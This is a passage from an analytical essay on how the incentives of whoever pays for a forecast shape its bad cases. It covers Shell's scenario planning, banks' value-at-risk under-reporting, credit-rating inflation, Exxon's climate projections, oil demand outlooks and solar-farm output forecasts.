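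Shell's managers already expected oil to stay cheap. Wack's team kept that as a scenario but spelled out what it required, including that producing countries would willingly run down their reserves to suit their customers. The team called it the three-miracle scenario. They presented this work in 1972, and between October 1973 and January 1974 the price of oil roughly quadrupled.

The planners had described the danger well, but by Wack's own account no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres had acted on the scenarios. Most managers found them interesting and carried on as before. Wack also warned against sets of three scenarios that differ along a single dimension, because managers treat the middle one as the forecast. Bear, base and bull cases are this kind of set.

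Shell's story is weak evidence that scenario planning works. It comes from the planners themselves, and it became famous because the shortage happened. Companies have little reason to publicise dramatic scenarios that never happened.

### Executives' ranges and what scenarios do to them

Surveys of executives show how mild a bad case can be when nobody asks for a detailed one. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey used ten years of surveys in which American finance executives made more than 13,300 forecasts of the stock market's return over the next year. Each executive gave an expected return, a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the low and high figures 80% of the time, but it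 did so only 36% of the time.

The executives' ranges caught 36% of outcomes. If the misses were evenly split between good and bad surprises, the market did worse than their 1-in-10 bad case about 32% of the time. If outcomes followed a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly, the ranges were a little over a third as wide as they should have been. Executives lowered their bad case in turbulent times, but not by enough, and their calibration was worst in those periods.

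This evidence is weaker than it might seem from the number of forecasts, because ten years contain only ten separate annual returns, and this decade included two severe market falls. But the executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' prospects, and their companies invested and borrowed more. The payer's influence doesn't easily explain the narrow ranges, since an executive gained nothing by giving a narrow range in a survey about the stock market.

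Experiments have given mixed results on whether scenarios would help. In 1993 the management researcher Paul Schoemaker reported that people widened their ranges after considering plausible scenarios, but could narrow them after considering far-fetched ones. People who reject an extreme scenario may become surer of what they already thought.

Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found in 2019 that people who predicted demand for products from past sales did worse if they also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. Their forecasts were less accurate, and they made worse decisions about how much to produce. They concentrated on whichever scenario agreed with the latest sales figure and discounted the other. After a good month, for example, they would tend to believe the optimistic scenario, although one good month is weak evidence about the next.

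In an experiment that Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues published in 2000, participants wrote the bad case themselves, which is closer to the analysts' situation. They predicted when they would finish their own tasks, and some first described how the work might go badly. This had little effect on their predictions, even when they thought the bad scenario plausible. But people predicting how long someone else would take did allow for plausible bad scenarios. None of these participants had a payer to please, so forecasters can neglect a bad case they have just written down even without financial pressure. An outsider who reads the same case may make better use of it.

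### Foresight and later profits

In their 2018 paper *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum tried to measure whether foresight benefits companies. They assessed companies in 2008 by comparing how much foresight each one needed, given how complex and changeable its business was, with how developed its foresight work was. By 2015, the companies whose foresight matched their needs were 33% more profitable than the average, and their growth in market value was 200% higher.

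Differences this large are somewhat suspicious, since few management practices triple a company's growth. The assessments relied on what managers said about their own companies, and managers of a thriving company may describe all its practices generously. Companies that failed or were taken over before 2015 have no 2015 results. If some of them had excellent foresight departments, leaving them out makes foresight look more useful than it was.

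Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a profitable company can afford planners who work on the distant future, while a struggling one may cut those planners before other staff. Measuring foresight seven years before the results doesn't rule this out, since companies that were doing well in 2008 were more likely than others to be doing well in 2015. A stronger study would follow companies that started or closed foresight departments for reasons unrelated to their profits. It would also record what the planners predicted and what the board then did, because a board can ignore every bad case its planners draw up.

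## Firms that estimate their own risks

Regulators require a bank to hold more capital when it reports more risk, whereas a company's planners can describe a disaster at no cost to their employer. Capital here means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. It is expensive to raise, especially for a bank that has just lost money, so the bank gains from a low estimate of its own risk.

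### Value-at-risk

Regulators let large banks measure their trading risk with their own models. The usual measure is value-at-risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. A bank with a 99% value-at-risk of $50 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. Value-at-risk is a bad-case threshold, much like a solar farm's P99, and anyone who knows the bank's daily results can calculate how often its losses exceed the threshold.

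*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes the capital rules that applied between 2002 and 2013. A bank's required capital was its 10-day 99% value-at-risk multiplied by at least 3. Banks usually calculated the 10-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by √10. At the minimum multiplier, a bank that reported a one-day figure of $50 million needed 50 × √10 × 3, or about $474 million, of capital. Reporting $40 million instead reduced the requirement by $95 million, to $379 million.

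Regulators tried to discourage under-reporting by counting breaches, the days on which losses exceeded the reported figure. After five breaches in a year, a bank faced extra scrutiny and a higher capital multiplier, which reached 4 at ten breaches. But a bank that under-reported by 20% would need more capital than an honest one only if its multiplier rose above 3.75. The penalty also came later, when capital might be easier to raise, and might never come if markets stayed calm.

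Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Losses should exceed an accurate 99% estimate on 1% of days, or 0.63 times in a quarter of about 63 trading days. Banks averaged far fewer of these breaches in 2002–2006 (0.09 a quarter) and 2010–2013 (0.15), but far more in 2007–2009 (1.52). These differences largely offset each other, so the overall average of 0.54 would by itself suggest no bias.

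A crisis that surprised everyone would produce this pattern at honest banks too, so the researchers removed the effects of market-wide shocks and lasting differences in skill by comparing each bank with other banks in the same quarter and with its own average. When a bank's equity (shareholders' capital as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Extra risk-taking can't explain this, because a bank with a riskier portfolio should report a higher value-at-risk and still exceed it on only one day in 100. The researchers estimate that such a bank under-reported its risk by about 20%. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed a figure that is 20% too low on about three days in 100.

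The banks least prepared for the crisis may have both lost capital and kept misjudging their risk. Begley and colleagues tested this at the five-breach threshold, since a bank that expects to cross it anyway has less to lose from further breaches. Banks with four to eight breaches in the past three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer. But a bad model would also cause repeated breaches, and only 24 observations were in the higher group.

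Better evidence comes from how banks built their models. When banks were short of capital, their reported value-at-risk followed past market volatility less closely. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova likewise found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods. These patterns are hard to explain as honest mistakes, which shouldn't depend on how much capital a bank has.

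*The Value of Diversity in Bank Credit Portfolios* (Banking Perspectives, 2018) presents the industry's opposing view that large banks' models are conservative and not a source of undue risk. The calm years support this view, since breaches were far rarer than they should have been. But during the crisis, when capital mattered most, breaches occurred at more than twice the expected rate.

### Several banks, one loan

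Large banks also use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and these estimates are harder to compare. If one bank reports an average default probability of 1% and another reports 2%, the second may simply lend to weaker companies.

*Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, which several banks share. If two banks report a 1% and a 2% chance of default for the same borrower in the same quarter, differences in their portfolios can't explain the gap. The method works less well for the share of a loan that a bank expects to lose after a default, because a bank that is good at recovering debts can honestly expect to lose less.

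An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), gives detailed figures for 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. One bank's default probabilities averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities. A main capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimates 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans whose typical default probability was 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point. Lowering a typical loan's estimated default probability from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the capital a bank must hold against it by about a sixth.

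Banks can disagree honestly about a borrower. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace disagreement to banks' credit models and private information as well as their incentives. Caution might also lead a bank both to hold more capital and to report higher risks, which would link the two without any intent to mislead. But Plosser and Santos still found the link when they followed the same bank over time. It was stronger for large and risky loans, where a low estimate would raise the bank's capital ratio more, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

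At banks with less capital, the reported default probabilities explained less of the variation in the interest rates the banks charged. These banks apparently set rates using information about their borrowers that they left out of their reports.

This research measures disagreement, so it can't show whether the low estimates were too low or the others too high. Plosser and Santos cite a German study by Behn and colleagues that looked at actual defaults. Banks reported lower default probabilities for loans whose capital requirement depended on the banks' own models than for loans under a standard formula, but the loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often.

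American evidence is less clear. Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large banks and found that only a few set default probabilities systematically above or below the median. Many did so when estimating losses after default, and these differences alone could make one bank's minimum capital twice another's for identical loans. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in how well banks recover their money.

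### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D for default. The three main agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Issuers, the companies and banks that sell the debt, pay most of the agencies' fees. An issuer pays less interest if its rating is high, so it wants a favourable estimate from the agency it pays.

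Issuers can also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for an opinion and hiring the most generous. This selection makes the published estimates too favourable even if every agency is honest, as happens when pessimistic analysts decline to cover a company. An agency that keeps losing business also has a reason to relax its standards, and Lucas (2023) writes in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that there is ample evidence of agencies doing so.

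The best-known failure involved mortgage securities. Before 2008, investment banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers. Investors in the bottom layer took the first losses, so the top layer could earn an AAA rating even if many of the loans were risky. The rating depended heavily on estimates of how likely borrowers were to default together. For example, suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than one in 10 million. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each loan has a 32% chance of default in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the top layer now loses money about one time in 10.

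Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Moody's employees testified that their managers had put revenue and market share ahead of the firm's reputation. But the fees Moody's earned may explain only part of its errors, as with stock analysts' errors for 2008, because the financial crisis also surprised people with no stake in the ratings.

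Comparing agencies with different payers is more informative. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose only for bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, for which the conflict of interest was greater.

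S&P's ratings may have been too harsh before the 1974 switch, so the higher ratings that followed could have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those paid by investors, possibly because issuers share more information with an agency they have hired. The switch is therefore good evidence that the payer affects the rating, but weaker evidence that payment by issuers makes ratings too high.

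Defenders of the system argue that an agency's business depends on investors' trust, so no single fee is worth a dishonest rating. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), critics reply that fear of regulatory penalties or a lost reputation doesn't deter agencies enough. The reputation argument is also weaker when a few clients pay a large share of the fees, as the banks that arranged mortgage securities did.

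Investors who pay for ratings also have a stake in them. A fund loses money if an agency downgrades a bond it owns, but would like a lower price on a bond it is about to buy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned toward the client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company's investors were more sophisticated. The evidence, which the researchers call preliminary, suggests that charging investors instead of issuers may change the direction of the bias without removing it.

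Some rating errors depend on the individual analyst. *Does rating analyst subjectivity affect corporate debt pricing?* (Fracassi, Petry and Tate, 2016) compares different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same quarter. Lasting differences between analysts explained 27% to 30% of the variation, far more than differences between the agencies. Analysts who had covered a company for longer were more optimistic about it and less accurate. The paper also cites work showing that analysts tended to favour companies they rated and later joined.

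### Exxon's projections and its public statements

Scientists at Exxon (ExxonMobil since a 1999 merger) forecast global warming well, even though the company had as much reason as any bank to prefer a low estimate of the harm it might cause. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, a 2023 study by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic colleagues.

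Exxon's 16 projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections from about the same period. Ten of Exxon's projections were statistically consistent with the warming that followed, two were too high and four were too low. The study also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures won't change. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and the academic and government projections averaged 69%.

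The 16 projections are a small sample, and they are not all independent, because several were versions of one 1985 model. The internal documents are also only those that have become public. But if Exxon had pressed its scientists to play down warming, their projections should have been lower than other scientists'. Ed Garvey, who worked on Exxon's climate research in the late 1970s, said in Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming—It Ignored Them* that the company had not tried to steer his team.

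ExxonMobil stressed doubt in public. An internal memo from 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013. Yet the company's own projections had an uncertainty of about ±21%, not much more than the ±16% in academic ones, and they ruled out the possibility that humans were causing no warming. Company scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2004 the company was still saying that scientific uncertainty limited its ability to judge the human role.

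ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. A spokesman told Scientific American that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers public. This is a fair point about the science, since five of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers. But few investors or voters read climate journals, and the company's public statements contradicted what its scientists had written there. (ExxonMobil has also accused Oreskes of a conflict of interest. A law firm that is suing oil companies says it paid her for 3.5 hours of consulting in 2017.)

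### Distorted forecasts and withheld ones

A low-capital bank's risk estimate and Exxon's public statements could both lead outsiders to expect too little harm. The bank reported an estimate that was too low, while Exxon had a sound forecast that it partly kept to itself and contradicted in public. This is probably because a bank's capital requirement rises as soon as it reports a higher figure, which gives it an incentive to use a model that produces low estimates. Exxon's projections cost it nothing while they stayed inside the company, and its managers could use accurate ones for planning.

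The tobacco industry also withheld what it knew. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts how cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. The report draws on the tobacco and oil cases because AI developers, too, know more about their products' risks than anyone else.

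In theory, firms should find it hard to hide a bad estimate. If investors assume the worst about any firm that stays silent, every firm with something better to report will speak up, until only the worst are silent. This reasoning fails when disclosure is costly, as Plosser and Santos note, or when outsiders don't know that an estimate exists. In 1982, few people outside Exxon could have known that the company had made a projection.

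When a firm withholds a forecast, disclosure rules, whistleblower protection or court orders can make it public. Those measures do little about a distorted forecast, because publishing a bank's distorted value-at-risk only gives more people the wrong number. Distorted forecasts need to be checked against later outcomes and compared with other forecasts of the same thing, and penalties need to outweigh the gain from distortion.

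A firm can also both withhold and distort its estimates, as the banks that priced loans using information missing from their reports seem to have done. And a disclosure rule can lead a firm to distort an estimate it would otherwise have withheld. If regulators had taxed Exxon according to its own warming projections, its managers would have had a strong reason to influence the scientists, or to stop funding them. Disclosure rules are therefore safer when someone the firm doesn't pay also checks the estimates.

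## Long-range energy outlooks

Once Exxon's climate projections became public, researchers could check them against measured temperatures. Oil companies also publish energy outlooks, which project how much oil, gas, wind and solar power the world will use. These projections are harder to check. An outlook usually covers the next 15 to 30 years, and its publisher releases a new edition every year or two.

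Companies cite these outlooks to defend investments that take decades to pay back. In August 2015, a Shell executive responded to investors' worries about the company's plan to drill off Alaska by saying that "hydrocarbons are going to be needed for an awfully long time", according to Greenpeace's *Forecasting Failure* (2017). Shell gave up the project the following month, at a cost of at least $7 billion.

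The main publishers have different interests. ExxonMobil, BP and Shell sell oil and gas, so they benefit from growing demand. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) represents governments that depend on oil sales. The International Energy Agency (IEA) works mainly for governments that import oil. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is part of the Department of Energy, but its charter requires it to be impartial. Neither agency sells energy, but the governments that fund them gain or lose when energy prices change.

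ExxonMobil's *The Outlook for Energy* (2014) says it is meant to guide the company's own investments and to inform the public. Using the forecasts for investment gives the company a reason to be accurate, but publishing them leaves room for persuasion. Greenpeace, citing a history of the company by the journalist Steve Coll, writes that ExxonMobil's public affairs department started the publication and aimed it at "informed influentials" such as investors and policymakers.

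### Forecasts and conditional scenarios

A forecast predicts what will happen, while a conditional scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. Finley (2024), in *What's Happening to Oil Market Forecasts?*, points out that OPEC, the IEA and the EIA all publish monthly reports that are essentially predictions for the next year or two. In their long-range outlooks, OPEC and the EIA each publish a main case with some alternatives, while the IEA publishes several scenarios without saying which is most likely.

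In *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) describes the International Energy Agency's three main scenarios. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in force or passed into law. The Stated Policies Scenario adds firm plans that governments haven't yet carried out. The third starts from the target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and works backwards to what the world would have to do to meet it.

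A projection is hard to score when it depends on conditions. Suppose an agency projects that the world will use 102 million barrels of oil a day in 2030 if governments carry out their plans, and the world uses 108 million. The model may have been wrong, or governments may have dropped their plans. Many readers will have taken 102 million as the forecast anyway, just as Wack found that managers given three scenarios take the middle one as the forecast.

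One way to test such a projection is to rerun the old model with the actual conditions. If it still produces 102 million, the model was wrong. But outsiders can do this only if the publisher has kept the model and lets them run it. A simpler test is to look for outcomes outside every published scenario, because the publisher can't explain them by saying that the world followed another of its scenarios.

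Neither test will detect whether a payer influenced which conditions the forecasters examined. Even if every scenario in an outlook is sound, the outlook will still mislead readers if none of the scenarios covers falling demand.

### Wind and solar

Greenpeace, which campaigns against oil companies, points out that ExxonMobil projected in 2005 that wind and solar would supply 1% of the world's energy by 2030. Greenpeace estimates that wind and solar reached that share in 2012.

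The projection is well documented. Greenpeace took it from a slide in an ExxonMobil presentation of September 2005, and Oil & Gas Journal reported the same figure, adding that the company expected wind and solar to grow by about 11% a year. According to Resilience's *ExxonMobil president sees long-term energy changes*, Rex Tillerson, then the company's president, put their 2030 share at less than 1%. The company was still projecting about 1% some years later, according to Lubes'n'Greases' *A Peek in ExMos Crystal Ball*.

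The 2012 date is less certain because Greenpeace estimated it by drawing a straight line between the years listed in ExxonMobil's 2014 tables. Wind and solar were growing faster each year, so a straight line would reach 1% too soon. But even if the estimate is off by three years, the company's projection was wrong by 15 years.

The main mistake was assuming too low a growth rate. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that wind output grew by an average of 23% a year over three decades and solar output by 44%. At 23% growth, output doubles every 3.3 years, compared with every 6.6 years at 11%. ExxonMobil (2009) still expected wind, solar and biofuels together to grow by nearly 10% a year and to supply about 2.5% of energy in 2030.

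Greenpeace compared BP's outlooks from 2011 to 2017 with what happened. In each edition, BP started from the latest, higher figure for renewable energy and predicted that growth would slow, and each time it underestimated growth. An unbiased forecaster should sometimes overestimate it. But these forecasts overlap, so they count as far fewer than seven independent tests.

Greenpeace also counted the obstacles that ExxonMobil, BP and Shell mentioned in their outlooks between 2013 and 2017. The companies mentioned the cost or unreliability of renewables 35 times and challenges to oil and gas four times. This looks like selective scepticism, although the count comes from a campaign group.

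Academics and public agencies made the same errors without oil money, which suggests that the money did not cause them. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections from nine teams that build integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and the climate and inform the UN's climate reports. The cost of installing solar power fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. On average, the teams had projected a fall of 2.6% a year, and none had projected as much as 6%.

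A solar system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 if costs had fallen at the average projected rate, and $54 if they had fallen 6% a year. The actual cost was about $20. The 2,905 forecasts came from nine teams, so they weren't all independent, but costs fell far more than any of them projected, including those that assumed strong climate policies and rapid innovation. The IEA's projections of solar costs were also much too high, even in its most favourable scenarios.

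The modellers' methods explain much of the error. Many used Wright's law, which holds that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling and production grows by 44% a year, the cost will fall by about 11% a year. But a model that minimises the cost of the energy system will then project implausibly fast growth in solar power. To prevent this, modellers capped solar power's growth rate and set a minimum for its cost.

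Nobody knew where to set those limits on solar's cost and growth, and each one made solar look more expensive or slower to spread. Real costs have repeatedly fallen below the assumed minimums. BP made a similar error. According to Greenpeace, BP's forecast for the average cost of American solar power in 2050 was higher than the financial adviser Lazard's estimate of the actual cost in 2016.

ExxonMobil and BP projected too little wind and solar, but so did the IEA and academic forecasters. The companies' low projections are therefore weak evidence that commercial funding biased them, unless the companies missed by more than the others did over the same years. Their interests may still have made them slower to correct the error.

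People also remember solar power because it succeeded. Way and colleagues note that most technologies don't get steadily cheaper. The cost of capturing carbon dioxide has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive in some cases. But a forecaster in 2010 could have done better on solar without luck. One forecast published that year applied Wright's law and was far more accurate than any projection the model teams or the IEA made at the time.

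### Oil demand over the next year

Short-range oil forecasts are easier to score. Finley examined the forecasts of annual demand growth that OPEC and the EIA made each January. Up to 2022, excluding the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021, OPEC's forecasts were too low, although one might expect a group of oil producers to overestimate demand. The EIA's were too high. After a year, OPEC raised its forecasts by an average of 130,000 barrels a day, and the EIA lowered its own by 90,000. Both errors are tiny in a market of about 100 million barrels a day.

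Finley argues that each forecaster's government readers complained about a different kind of surprise. Oil exporters suffer when the market is weaker than they expected, so OPEC's forecasters had a reason to guess low. American officials worried about shortages and high prices, so the EIA's forecasters had a reason to guess high. Like the fruit grower who wants frost warnings, these governments used the forecasts they paid for to prepare for trouble. Finley infers this from the pattern of errors, and no one has tested it directly.

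The pattern changed as governments began to plan to use less oil. Between 2001 and 2020, OPEC's January forecast was higher than the EIA's only twice, but it was higher every year from 2021 to 2024. Finley suspects that forecasts of oil demand have become arguments about climate policy. OPEC's members want to show that the world still needs their oil, while the countries behind the IEA and the EIA have promised to cut emissions.

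A forecast that suits its funder can still be right. In January 2023, OPEC predicted that oil demand would grow by 2.2 million barrels a day that year, while the IEA predicted 1.9 million and the EIA 1.1 million. OPEC came closest, but its forecast a year earlier, of 4.2 million, had the largest error of the three. The 2023 result is open to dispute, because in mid-2024 OPEC's estimate of demand growth in 2023 was still 500,000 barrels a day above the other two.

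The forecasts for 2026 will provide another test. The News International's *OPEC slashes 2026 oil demand growth forecast to 400,000 BPD* (2026) reports that OPEC first expected demand to grow by 1.4 million barrels a day. In February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. OPEC's original forecast could hardly have allowed for the war. But in October OPEC still expected demand to grow by 200,000 barrels a day, whereas by June the IEA had expected it to fall by 1.1 million, according to World Oil's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears* (2026). Xinhua's *Global oil demand to see slower growth in 2026* (2026) reports that OPEC also raised its forecast of growth in 2027 to 2.6 million.

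Oil companies don't always predict that demand for oil will grow. Finley recalls that during the pandemic BP argued that demand might never return to its earlier level. By 2024, demand was at a record high.

### Whose bad case is missing

OPEC's June 2026 outlook forecasts that oil demand will rise to 124.1 million barrels a day in 2050, compared with 122.9 million in the previous edition, according to Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026). S&P Global's *OPEC hikes 2050 oil demand forecast again* (2026) notes that OPEC has raised its long-term forecast three years in a row and sees "no peak in oil demand on the horizon".

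The IEA's range is much lower. In its 2025 Stated Policies Scenario, demand peaks at 102 million around 2030 (IEA, *Stepping up the pace of change?*), while in its Current Policies Scenario, demand reaches 113 million in 2050 (IEA, *Expanding the world we know*). Evans reports that the 2026 edition changed the main scenarios little but added one in which governments respond to the war by moving away from oil faster. In that scenario, demand falls to 97 million in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*.

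OPEC's figure for 2050 is 11 million barrels a day above even the IEA's Current Policies Scenario. Part of that gap is already present in the starting figures, which are 105.1 million in 2025 for OPEC and about 100 million in 2024 for the IEA, probably because the two organisations don't count the same liquids as oil. OPEC expects growth of 18% by 2050, compared with 13% in the IEA's scenario.

An investor in a new oilfield most needs to know what happens if demand falls. Since 2022, OPEC has published an alternative scenario in line with the Paris climate agreement, but its headline forecast is for demand to grow. ExxonMobil's *2018 Outlook for Energy* likewise has one base case and tests how changes in particular assumptions would affect it. Shell published two full scenarios in 2013, but Greenpeace complains that oil and gas remained dominant in both.

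For a country that imports oil, the bad case is that demand keeps growing after companies have stopped investing in supply. The IEA dropped its Current Policies Scenario after 2019, so the next five editions of its outlook had no main scenario that assumed governments would introduce no further policies. In 2024 it said the risk of too little investment had "receded". A year later it restored the scenario and estimated that the world would need another 25 million barrels a day from new projects within a decade, S&P Global reports. The scenario also had the most warming, so dropping it hid a bad case from people threatened by climate change too.

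Atkinson and Sieminski (2026), writing for the National Center for Energy Analytics, accuse the IEA of having favored projections of falling oil demand. Atkinson used to run the IEA's oil industry and markets division, and Sieminski worked as a Wall Street analyst and later headed the EIA. Other critics have more obvious interests. Saudi Arabia's energy minister compared the IEA's 2021 plan for net-zero emissions to a sequel to the film *La La Land*. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose government wants companies to produce more oil and gas, called the IEA's projections of a peak in oil demand "nonsensical".

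Some evidence supports the critics who say the IEA favours clean energy. Finley found that the IEA lowered its Stated Policies figure for 2030 demand three years running while actual demand rose. But the IEA also underestimated solar power for years, when an agency that favoured clean energy should have overestimated it. This counts only partly against the critics, because many of those solar projections date from before 2021, when the IEA published its first net-zero plan.

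The restored scenario has led to the opposite accusation. AGSI, a research institute, writes that the scenario returned under pressure from Washington. The United States contributes more to the IEA's budget than any other member, according to Oman Observer's *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030*. The agency's director, Fatih Birol, denied the accusation to BusinessDay and cited growing political and economic uncertainty. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Even if American pressure was the reason, the IEA now covers a possibility it probably should never have dropped.

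### What an error band would add

The IEA attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so nobody can check their calibration. Way and colleagues show how a forecaster can provide probabilities. They measure how fast and how erratically a technology's costs have fallen, then calculate a central forecast and a band that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The band is wider for technologies with erratic costs, for those with short records and for dates further ahead.

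Researchers tested these bands by making forecasts from past dates, using only what people knew then, and comparing them with what followed. In about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. The forecasts depend on how much of a technology people build, so researchers can score them afterwards using the amount actually built.

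Oil demand depends more on governments and wars, so bands based on past errors would be less reliable. They would also be too narrow if electric cars changed the market more than any past event in the record. But they would give an investor or an importing country some idea of how wrong the central forecast might be.

OPEC's forecast for 2030 will be easy to check, even without uncertainty bands. OPEC expects oil demand of 113.3 million barrels a day, 8.2 million more than in 2025. If its forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, demand will have to grow by 1.8 million barrels a day each year from 2028 to 2030 to reach that level. In the IEA's 2025 Stated Policies Scenario, demand grows by only about 2 million barrels a day in total between 2024 and 2030.

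## Forecasts written to finance solar farms, wind farms and toll roads

Oil outlooks rarely include the probability of their bad cases. Engineering firms that forecast the output of solar and wind farms have to include it, because lenders use the forecasts to decide how large a loan a plant can repay. The plant's developer hires the firm. Developers finance toll roads in much the same way, using traffic forecasts.

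### How a forecast becomes a loan

The consultant uses measurements of the sun or wind at the site to calculate what the equipment could produce in a typical year. The consultant then subtracts losses from causes such as breakdowns, dirt on the panels, or the slower wind that reaches turbines standing behind others. The result is the P50. Developers use such estimates both to judge whether a project is viable and to persuade financiers, according to *Wind Plant Preconstruction Estimates* (2020), a guide from the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL).

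The consultant then estimates how wrong the P50 could be. Suppose the sunshine data could be off by 4% of output and the model of the plant by 3%, while the weather varies by 2.5% from year to year. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(4² + 3² + 2.5²), or 5.6%. For a plant with a P50 of 200,000 megawatt-hours a year:

P90 = 200,000 × (1 − 1.282 × 0.056) ≈ 185,600

The P99 uses 2.326 in place of 1.282, which gives about 174,000, or 87% of the P50.

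Lenders want a plant's income, after running costs, to exceed its loan payments by some margin. They usually calculate that income from the P90, according to PVPMC's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide for solar modellers, but some use the P50 and ask for a larger margin. kWh Analytics' *Solar Risk Assessment* (2021) describes a typical American solar project that sells electricity for $30 a megawatt-hour, has running costs of $13 a megawatt-hour, and must earn 1.30 times its loan payments at the P50. On those terms, the example plant would have $3.4 million a year left after running costs, of which it could promise the bank $2.62 million and leave $0.78 million for the owners. If running costs stay fixed, the plant can't make its loan payments out of its income in a year when it produces less than about 174,000 megawatt-hours, which is also its P99.

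A higher P50 means a bigger loan. If the consultant's forecast had been 5% higher, at 210,000 instead of 200,000, the developer could have promised the bank $2.85 million a year and borrowed nearly 9% more. Many developers also sell their plants before anyone has several years of output to compare with the forecast. S&P Global (2020) notes that people involved in a project can be "financially motivated" to raise the estimate. They may not need to pressure a consultant to do so. Bank of America's *Utility-scale solar* reports that developers often consult several engineering firms, whose estimates differ by about 3%. A developer can then use the highest estimate, much as companies shop for credit ratings.

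### Solar farms that miss their forecasts

In 2020 kWh Analytics compared the actual output of about 30% of America's larger solar projects with the P50s used to finance them, using data from 10 of the 15 biggest owners. After adjusting for the weather, output was 6.3% below the P50 on average. A quarter of the projects fell short by more than 10%, while the best quarter met their forecasts. With a 6.3% shortfall, the example plant could still pay the bank, but its owners' income would fall from $0.78 million to about $0.41 million. Project Finance likewise reports that shortfalls of this size halve the cash that owners receive.

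The forecasts' bad cases were much too mild. Results below the P99, which should have occurred in one year in 100, occurred in about one in six, and about one project in eight stayed below its P99 over several years. Ordinary weather doesn't easily explain this persistence. If each project had an independent 1-in-6 chance of a bad result each year, only one in 36 would have bad results two years running. In *Your solar model is wrong*, Chaudhari and Campanelli compare the problem to forgetting about a road closure on a commute, which makes the driver late every day, while ordinary variations in traffic average out.

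Later results were no better. Project Finance NewsWire's *Solar Output Forecasts* reports shortfalls of 5% to 13% for 350 projects between 2011 and 2020, with a noticeable decline after 2016. kWh Analytics' *2022 Solar Generation Index* puts the average shortfall for 2021 at nearly 8%.

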